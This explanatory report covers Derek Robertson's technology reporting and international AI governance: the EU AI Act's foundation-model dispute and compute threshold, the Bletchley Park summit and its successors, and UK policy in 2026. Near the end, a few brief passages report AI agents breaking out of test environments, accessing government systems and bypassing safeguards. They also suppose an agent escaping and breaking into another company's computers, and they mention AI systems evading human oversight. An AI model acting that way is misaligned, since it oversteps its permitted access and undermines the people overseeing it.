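# Derek Robertson on international AI governance: the EU AI Act and global summits

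## Who Derek Robertson is and what record of the coverage can be consulted

Derek Robertson is a journalist who reported for Digital Future Daily, a newsletter on emerging technology and politics from the news organisation POLITICO. Robertson's time there overlapped with two early attempts to govern artificial intelligence across borders. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which sets binding rules for AI systems sold or used in the member states that companies can be fined for breaking. In November 2023, the United Kingdom brought governments and AI companies together for the first AI Safety Summit, which mainly produced a non-binding statement of shared concern.

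### The law, the summits and some terms

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission drafts EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council must both adopt the same text before it becomes law. EU citizens elect the Parliament directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each amends the draft separately, and their negotiators usually settle the differences in *trilogues*, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. Reporters depend on leaked drafts, participants willing to talk and the press conference at the end, so the first accounts of a deal often appear well before the legal text. The AI Act's trilogues produced a political deal in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024.

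Much of the late argument was about *foundation models*. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021 for large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model may underlie a chatbot, a coding tool and a program that sorts job applications, so its developer may not know how it will be used. This is awkward for a law that grades AI systems by their use, as the Commission's proposal mostly did. The final law calls these models *general-purpose AI models*.

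At the summit, the British government used the term *frontier AI* to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A model can therefore drop out of the category when better ones appear. The summit's statement is called the Bletchley Declaration after Bletchley Park, the country house where the summit took place and where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

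### Robertson's career and the newsletter

South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival and conference in Austin, Texas, published a short biography of Robertson, who was listed for a session on 10 March 2024. SXSW's *Derek Robertson* describes Robertson as a contributor to POLITICO Magazine and a reporter for Digital Future Daily, covering emerging technology, politics and the culture of Silicon Valley. Robertson had also written for The Atlantic, The New Republic and The Ringer, worked as digital editor of Indianapolis Monthly, and taught at Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis. Participants supply SXSW's programme descriptions, so the biography is probably close to Robertson's own account, which is good enough evidence for a job title.

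It is unclear whether Robertson still writes for the newsletter. The latest clear confirmation of the job dates from March 2024. Robertson was evidently still publishing on technology and politics that July, because two articles described below deal with JD Vance as Donald Trump's new running mate and with Kamala Harris's run for president, but the listing that records them names no publication. More recently, a Derek Robertson has reviewed books and films for the Washington Examiner. The author's note under *Coppola, Lucas, Spielberg, and why Hollywood doesn't make 'em like they used to* (2026) mentions "a writer based in New York" and no POLITICO role. The name is common, so the byline does not establish that this is the same person or that the POLITICO reporter has changed jobs.

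Digital Future Daily began in the spring of 2022. POLITICO's global managing editor, Sudeep Reddy, said it covered the next wave of technology and called the editor Steve Heuser its "architect" in a staff memo announcing Heuser's promotion to global technology editor. Talking Biz News published the memo, which is congratulatory and so is better evidence of the newsletter's date and purpose than of its quality. Heuser took up the post in 2022 and has since left POLITICO in a restructuring, as Roush reported in *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures* (2026).

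In the memo, Reddy wanted the technology staff on both continents to work more closely together, and credited POLITICO's European policy reporters with having "owned" the coverage of the technology battles in Brussels. With those colleagues, a newsletter writer covering European subjects does not need to report a trilogue first-hand, and can instead point readers to the Brussels team's story and add a paragraph on why Americans should care.

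That is ordinary practice for a daily policy newsletter. It goes out by email, typically with a short analysis at the top and briefer items underneath, such as an interview, a new poll or links to colleagues' reporting. The writer has only hours to prepare each issue, and much of the work is choosing and explaining what other people have found or said. A single issue can therefore include the writer's judgement, an interviewee's opinion and facts reported by a colleague, all within a few hundred words.

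### The Benton Institute's digests

The Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, an American communications policy nonprofit, summarizes news articles in a few sentences each. Its page *Derek Robertson* collects summaries of ten articles by Robertson, and the page's mobile edition has four others. The listings give no dates, but the articles tied to an election or a news event run from autumn 2022 to summer 2024.

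Only one of the fourteen is mainly about a foreign government. It concerns Elon Musk's quarrel with Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who also presided over the electoral tribunal. Sá Pessoa and Ortutay, in *What to know about Elon Musk's 'free speech' feud with a Brazilian judge*, describe a clash over free speech, far-right accounts and misinformation on Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. On 7 April 2024, Musk wrote on X that de Moraes should "resign or be impeached" (Jackson, 2024, *Elon Musk's Malign Influence in Brazil*). A US House committee later released a sealed Brazilian court order showing that the tribunal had told Musk to take down about 150 accounts.

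Robertson's headline compared governments to "mods", the moderators of online forums. According to Robertson, Musk's attack on the judge had spread a Brazilian argument about censorship to conservatives around the world. Like the AI Act, the Brazilian dispute involved a public authority outside the United States trying to impose rules on companies run from there. But the dispute was about speech on a social network, and the authority was a court enforcing orders against particular accounts, so the article is weak evidence of what Robertson thought of a general law on AI.

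Nearly everything else is about American politics. Three articles rest on opinion polls or report them:

- One begins from the observation that frontier technology had been less partisan than most policy subjects, and suggests that this might be changing.
- Another covers a survey of nearly 1,000 people on the sometimes conflicting views of AI that Trump and Trump's allies had expressed. Robertson thought the results might give pause to supporters of open-source AI, to "accelerationists", who want the technology to advance as fast as possible, and to Republicans ready to follow Trump.
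- The last is about voters' qualified approval of the Senate's AI "road map", a bipartisan plan for legislation published in May 2024.

The road map article is the closest the digests come to AI regulation itself. Robertson described Washington as "fumbling" through possible rules while the technology kept changing with little oversight. Some of the rules dealt with global competition, some with deepfakes, and others would have had the government examine its own use of AI before telling anyone else what to do. The article is critical of American lawmaking but does not compare it with Brussels, which had by then finished negotiating its law.

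Several other articles cover the movement of money and people from Silicon Valley into politics. Before the elections of 8 November 2022, Robertson wrote about the chance that two venture capitalists would enter the Senate together. Vance was a candidate that year, and in 2024 Robertson wrote about his politics again under the headline "From Thiel-ism to Trumpism", a reference to the investor Peter Thiel. When Trump spoke at length about AI and mentioned $12 million in campaign money from unnamed Bay Area "super-geniuses", Robertson read the remark as a sign that Trump had become the standard-bearer of Silicon Valley's right-leaning, crypto-friendly wing. The article on Harris presented the 2024 election as a choice between two visions of the future, both shaped by California.

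Robertson also wrote about Republican senators who had come to support subsidies for technology and advanced manufacturing, partly to compete with China. An article on Governor Gavin Newsom's plan to remove smartphones from California's classrooms contrasted it with a time when getting children connected was an easy political win. Another article, which sounds like the oldest of the set, is about crime in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting.

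For the period of the summit and the AI Act deal, the most useful item is "Why Altman and Musk pose a problem for Washington". The Benton Institute's *November 2023* (2023) gives its date. That month, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a few days. Robertson argued that this episode and Musk's takeover of Twitter together exposed how much power a very small group of people held over society, and that individual personalities and fortunes count for far more in Silicon Valley's startups than in the consensus-minded bureaucracies of most large American companies. The articles on Brazil, on Trump's donors and on the venture capitalists who ran for the Senate also deal with the power of a few individuals.

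The digest presents that argument as the article's own, not an interviewee's. Other digests need more careful reading. One is about *Techlash*, a book by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. Wheeler blames outdated tools for the failure to rein in the largest technology companies, and wants new agencies with wide powers. Robertson labelled this "regulatory futurism" and explained it. Citing the article as Robertson's call for new agencies would misattribute Wheeler's view.

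The same risk is plainer in an interview with Jenna Leventoff, a senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union. Robertson asked the questions, and Leventoff called AI both overhyped and a little under-hyped and praised Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A reporter doesn't take a side by quoting a French minister who opposes strict rules for foundation models, or a summit delegate who favours them. The choice of whom to quote is evidence of little more than what the reporter found newsworthy.

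### Gaps in the record

None of the fourteen digests deals with the AI Act or the Bletchley summit, but this is weak evidence about what Robertson wrote. The Benton Institute selects articles for readers interested in American communications policy, who had less reason than most to read about EU legislative negotiations. The sample is also very small, since a weekday newsletter runs to roughly 250 issues a year and the datable digests alone span more than a year and a half.

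The sources used here do not include the newsletter's own issues, which would settle most of these questions. Without them, it is impossible to tell which parts of the AI Act negotiations or the summit Robertson covered, whom Robertson interviewed about them, or whether Robertson judged either one a success. It is also impossible to assess how accurate the coverage was or whether Robertson's views changed as events unfolded. Other writers may well have cited Robertson on Europe or the summits, but the search for such citations was incomplete, so their absence here does not mean that none exist.

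The article on Altman and Musk appeared after the Bletchley summit and before the AI Act deal. It is evidence that in November 2023 Robertson saw concentrated private power in technology as a problem for Washington. It doesn't establish that Robertson wanted Washington to copy Brussels, since someone can hold that view and still think the AI Act is a bad remedy.

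## The EU AI Act and the dispute over foundation models

The Commission modelled its 2021 proposal on EU product safety law and made the duties on an AI system depend on its purpose. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* describes a ban on uses that pose "unacceptable risk", safeguards and oversight for "high-risk" systems, and no restrictions on most other uses. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the law's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and migration. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that the EU already regulates under the laws in Annex I.

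Classifying AI systems by risk according to their use works when a system has a specific purpose, which a foundation model lacks. Lawmakers could place every duty on the company selling the finished product, such as software for sorting job applications, but that company usually can't see the model's training data or change much about how the model behaves. They could instead call the model high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, but that would make nearly every large model high-risk.

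The Council's drafts moved from the first answer towards the second. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace them through three presidencies, the six-month terms in which national governments chair the Council. Slovenia excluded general-purpose AI unless someone sold or used it for an application the law already covered. France added some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system, and the Czech Republic then proposed the full set of duties. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

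### The Parliament's position and Spain's tiers

Members of the European Parliament adopted their negotiating position on 14 June 2023, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstaining. Agence Europe reported that trilogues began the same evening. The Parliament's text gave developers of foundation models their own duties, regardless of how anyone later used the models. Developers would have to register each model in a public database and disclose, among other things, the computing power it required, its capabilities and limits, and the risks they could foresee.

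Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) argued for rules of this kind late in the negotiations. Its researchers said that the EU cannot hold developers to account for models it knows little about. Companies that build on a model are poorly placed to fix this by contract, because the developer often has more bargaining power.

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and looked for a compromise. Before the trilogue of 24 October, it circulated a plan with three tiers. All foundation models would meet some transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones would face more. Spain wanted to identify these by computing power. A further tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft from April, had already defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources above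 a very high threshold.

Tiers had an obvious attraction for Europeans, since the strictest rules would fall mostly on American companies. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would let competitors to the major companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". The law firm DLA Piper noted in *EU AI Act update* (2023) that the negotiators seemed close to agreement after the October trilogue.

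That same day, the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer of foundation models, objected to the threshold. In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), they argued that the computation used in training is unrelated to a model's risk, that lawmakers would have to keep updating any fixed number, and that developers could easily evade it. Google (2023) also doubted that size thresholds were good proxies for risk.

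But the Forum and Aleph Alpha proposed requirements for all developers instead of asking for an exemption. Every developer would have to document its models and test them internally. Those that kept their models closed would also have to let vetted outsiders attack the models before release and accept independent audits afterwards.

Spain's draft of 5 November kept the tiered approach. Every provider would have to supply technical documentation and show that it complied with copyright law, while providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Two days later Spain proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce some of these duties, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) records. The negotiators still disagreed about who would define "most powerful".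 The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law coming into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

### The breakdown of 10 November and the joint paper

The plan then lost the support of the EU's largest countries. On 9 November, in the Council's working group on telecommunications, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models. At a technical meeting the next day, France, Germany and others asked the negotiators to withdraw the tiered approach, and the Parliament's representatives walked out, according to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The immediate reason, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), was that Spain had no clear mandate to negotiate.

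Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, was among those who left. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner recalled giving the law a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance then. Five days later, Zenner put the odds of finishing it before the 2024 European elections at about even.

On 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI, not the technology, so a risk-based law should regulate general-purpose systems and leave the models underneath them to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory element was a *model card*, a document giving facts such as a model's size, intended use, limitations and results in bias and security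 tests.

A governance body could check the cards, but no one would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period without correcting the breaches, the EU could set up sanctions after a further impact assessment. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, defending the approach as necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

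The three governments also opposed a two-tier code. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the big providers had to follow the code. This is a reasonable objection to two tiers, but an odd argument for lighter rules, because it assumes that customers value rules.

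The claim about applications has some merit, since a model does nothing until someone runs it, but one flaw in a model can appear in every product built on it. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the joint paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to the thousands of small companies and public agencies that adapt their models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance also wanted requirements on foundation models. It represents smaller technology companies, which are presumably more likely to buy a model than to train one.

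Bareis also dismissed the codes as lofty principles with no outside check or sanction. That is slightly overstated, because the governments did provide for possible sanctions later and a body that might check model cards. But they did not say how long the observation period would last, and a developer could have ignored the code throughout it without being fined.

Stanford CRFM assessed each of its proposed disclosures and judged that most would cost developers very little, because they already collect the information for their own use. It expected "some cost" for describing data sources, summarising the data and reporting risks. The estimate is informal and leaves out legal costs, which could matter a good deal to a start-up. The researchers could not confidently estimate the cost of the duties in their upper tier, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building a model in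 that tier.

### The lobbying attributed to Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Kohn and van Neerven attribute the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies. Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Meyer (2023) notes in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Cédric O led Mistral's lobbying. O, a co-founder of the company and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron, was Macron's minister for the digital economy until 2022. Germany's government openly championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch.

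This shows access and a shared interest, and the timing fits. It doesn't show that the companies dictated the paper, and Meyer offers the link as a likely motive. Aleph Alpha's October statement is some evidence that they didn't, because the company endorsed compulsory documentation and, for closed models, outside audits, which is more than the governments asked for. Aleph Alpha may have said something different in private, but its public position was closer to Spain's than the joint paper was.

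### The Parliament's refusal and the deal

In Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), an unnamed Parliament official called the joint paper "a declaration of war." Voss answered that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. But the Parliament could not outvote the three governments, which represented nearly half of the EU's population, and Table.Media foresaw no qualified majority in the Council for binding rules on models.

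The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept two tiers, and proposed to identify systemic risk initially by computing power. All providers would produce model cards, and the Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice to help them comply. The draft did not mention sanctions.

The dispute continued at a meeting on 27 November, when the Spanish presidency, now negotiating for a divided Council, told the Parliament's team that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports the Parliament's reply that it could accept a code if basic binding duties came with it, and if models posing systemic risks faced binding rules on testing and cybersecurity.

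The final trilogue opened at 3pm on 6 December. Negotiators settled the terms for models within the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition and on national security. They reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December. The deal kept the codes as a supplement to the rules. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed on models, while the Council had the advantage on security.

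That seems right about the principle, since the duties are binding. But the details are closer to the Commission's compromise, as Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* noted during the talks. The Parliament gave up on applying the same rules to every foundation model.

Few of the lobby groups were satisfied. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained that virtual assistants would remain "basically unregulated", and trade groups for American technology companies objected to the burden. Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* that Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum was happier and welcomed the provisions for smaller companies. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

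### The two tiers and the computing threshold

The Act requires providers of all general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

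Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does when the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The threshold is a total, which a slower computer can reach by running for longer, although Agence Europe's report of the deal called it a computing speed.

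Developers can estimate the total before training starts. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over three times the threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data needs about 6.3 × 10^24, so the presumption doesn't apply. It would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in the estimate.

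For the lower tier, the Commission's guidelines take 10^23 training operations, plus the ability to generate language, images from text or video from text, as the sign of a general-purpose model, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). This boundary is less fixed, because a model below that figure can still qualify if it is general enough. The 70-billion-parameter model used 63 times that many operations.

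Lawmakers knew that computation is a rough measure. The Act's recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that the threshold should change with the technology and that benchmarks should supplement it. A provider may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below it, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set. The annex also includes the number of registered users, which partly preserves Spain's third tier.

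Stanford CRFM wanted the main test to be impact on society, measured for example by numbers of users and dependent applications. Impact is closer to what the law is meant to catch, but nobody can count users before release, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computation it has bought. The Forum and Aleph Alpha were right that a fixed number would need revision as training methods improve. The Commission can revise it, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

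### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The rules for models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in the products under Annex I. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July.

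The Parliament had approved them on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the liberal Renew group and groups further right wanted more simplification, while the Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the law at all.

Some of the amendments made the Act stricter. Lawmakers banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. They also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. With some exceptions, it is now the sole supervisor of AI systems made by the same corporate group as the underlying model, so one office can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it.

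The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) summarises its powers, drawing on an article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. The AI Office can demand documents, commission its own evaluation of a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those discussions fail.

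The powers do not extend to every model, because the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, got out of a developer's test environment and broke into another company's computers. The developer could invoke the exemption more easily if the agent ran on an unreleased model than on one already on sale in Europe.

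## The Bletchley Park summit and the meetings that followed

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, wanted governments to test the most capable AI models before release. He sought AI companies' agreement to this instead of passing a law like the EU's.

### Why Sunak called the summit

In June 2023, Sunak opened a technology conference with a call for quick action to keep Britain among the world's "tech capitals" (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). That month he agreed with President Joe Biden to host an international summit on AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* reports another ambition from that summer, to make the UK the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain had left the EU and had no vote on the AI Act, so hosting a summit was one of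 the few ways it could still influence other countries' rules.

Sunak gave the fullest explanation on 26 October, a week before the summit. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and might, in the worst case, escape human control, and that only governments could deal with such risks. Sandle (2023) reported for Reuters in *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* that he hoped the participants would agree on what the risks were and set up a global panel to assess them. But he also opposed rushing into regulation before governments understood the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI*.

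### The guest list and China

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan the summit, expected about 100 guests because Bletchley Park is small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people came. Of the 40 industry organisations on the published list, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

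The invitation to China caused the most argument. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) notes that Western governments treated China as an adversary in espionage, cyber security and AI, and Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed the same day that China had accepted, but LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) shows that ministers were still waiting to see whether Chinese officials would attend. They attended, and China joined the declaration on the first day.

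### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers familiar concerns such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, and "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. People might deliberately misuse the most capable models, or developers might fail to make a model behave as they intended. The governments were especially worried about cyber security, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and accepted that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible.

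They agreed on an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and having each country develop its own risk-based policies, including better tests and more openness from developers. They also resolved to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

The declaration is not binding. It sets no deadlines, penalties or threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and it creates no body to check what governments do. The governments undertook to act "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ. Under the declaration, developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the governments only "encourage" them to be open about how they meet it.

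The declaration also mentions codes of conduct favourably. France, Germany and Italy therefore did not contradict anything they had agreed at Bletchley when, 17 days later, they proposed codes in place of binding rules for foundation models.

Accounts differ on the number of signatories because some count the EU as a country. The official list has 29 entries, made up of 28 countries and the EU. A UK government press release (2023) also counts 28 countries and mentions the EU separately. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. It was on the 2023 guest list, according to LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?*, but is not on the declaration's original list.

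### The testing plan and the new institute

On the second day, a smaller group discussed how to test models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. China was not among them. Leaving it out was reasonable, since China could discuss general risks without seeing how useful an American model was for hacking, but it also left Chinese developers outside the testing plan.

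The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The session's statement is weaker, saying that participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests for national security, safety and social risks before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated models developed in their own countries, and planned to share the results, where safe, with countries where companies would deploy the models. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models.

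The statement does not specify how early a tester would get access, which tests a model had to pass or what would happen if it failed. Most of the companies were American, so the US government had the main responsibility under this plan. Britain could test an American model before release only if the developer agreed.

Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute. Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, a four-month-old team of evaluators, into a permanent body and kept Ian Hogarth as its chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists risks for it to study, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute would also test open-source models. It had priority access to new British supercomputers, and partnerships with Singapore and a new American institute. It was meant to stop developers "marking their own homework",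 but they could still choose whether to submit their models for testing.

Governments also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. The report was the closest thing to the global panel Sunak had wanted.

Some participants wanted to go much further. According to the chair's summary, several expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, testing models early in training, or requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants left these ideas for the next summits.

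### Future risks and present harms

Critics objected to the agenda before the summit began. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports experts' complaint that Sunak focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harm AI was already doing. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity and saying it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on the opening day, also wanted AI safety to include present harms.

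Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor at Oxford, argued in the university's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are "often no better than random", and doubted that much could come of it. The unions had a different complaint, about who was at risk and who had been invited, which would stand even if the forecasts were good.

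The organisers replied that governments could work on both. In the chair's summary, they reported that participants had discussed election interference, discrimination and inequality, and that many wanted governments to tackle these with the same urgency as frontier risks. They also pointed to work elsewhere, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list included several organisations known for work on present harms, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

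The critics were nevertheless right about the priorities. Four of the summit's five official objectives concerned frontier AI, as did the whole agenda in the declaration. The summit acknowledged and discussed present harms but gave them no work programme of their own. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how speculative the frontier risks were, and on that point the critics' case looks weaker than it did in 2023. In November 2026, a committee of British MPs wrote that AI agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". These incidents are far from catastrophic, but they are the kind of control problem that the declaration described.

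Most of the early praise came from people with an interest in the summit's success. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the institute in quotations in the British government's own press release. Germany was less enthusiastic in the same release, "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's foundation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a later report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is better evidence because it calls the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise while otherwise criticising British policy. The MPs also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

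### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, including China's. The summit's most substantial product was a set of voluntary commitments from 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The commitments took up some of the stronger ideas from Bletchley, but the companies chose their own thresholds. Leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their safety institutes, in a declaration that put innovation and inclusion alongside safety.

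France dropped "safety" from the title and called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Bengio's full report had appeared the month before, but much of the attention in Paris went to investment, jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. About 60 governments and international bodies, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the UK refused. The UK government found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

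Days later, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber attacks and weapons and would not work on bias, which had been part of its mission at Bletchley. Britain and France had both moved away from the 2023 agenda, but in different directions.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was mostly about access to AI and its use in development. More than 80 governments and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and the UK. Leading companies made voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These commitments are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but they give governments no authority over a dangerous model.

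The growing number of participants probably explains some of the change. Few countries have a company that trains frontier models, but nearly all want affordable access to them. It is also easier to get 80 governments to endorse the benefits of AI than to accept limits on it.

### The UK's position on legislation in 2026

Britain still has no law specifically for frontier models. Andy Burnham's Labour government spent the autumn under pressure to pass one, partly because of the incidents involving AI agents. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the MPs' committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan,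 2026).

Later that month, at Labour's annual conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because the country lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Narayan saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, put this to John Buyers, a technology lawyer, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

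By 12 October, Narayan's tone had changed. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan's statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), announced plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, but no frontier AI bill. Narayan proposed instead to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health, energy and water. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that ministers were considering how to find and report near misses, and how to protect those services from AI systems that evade human oversight.

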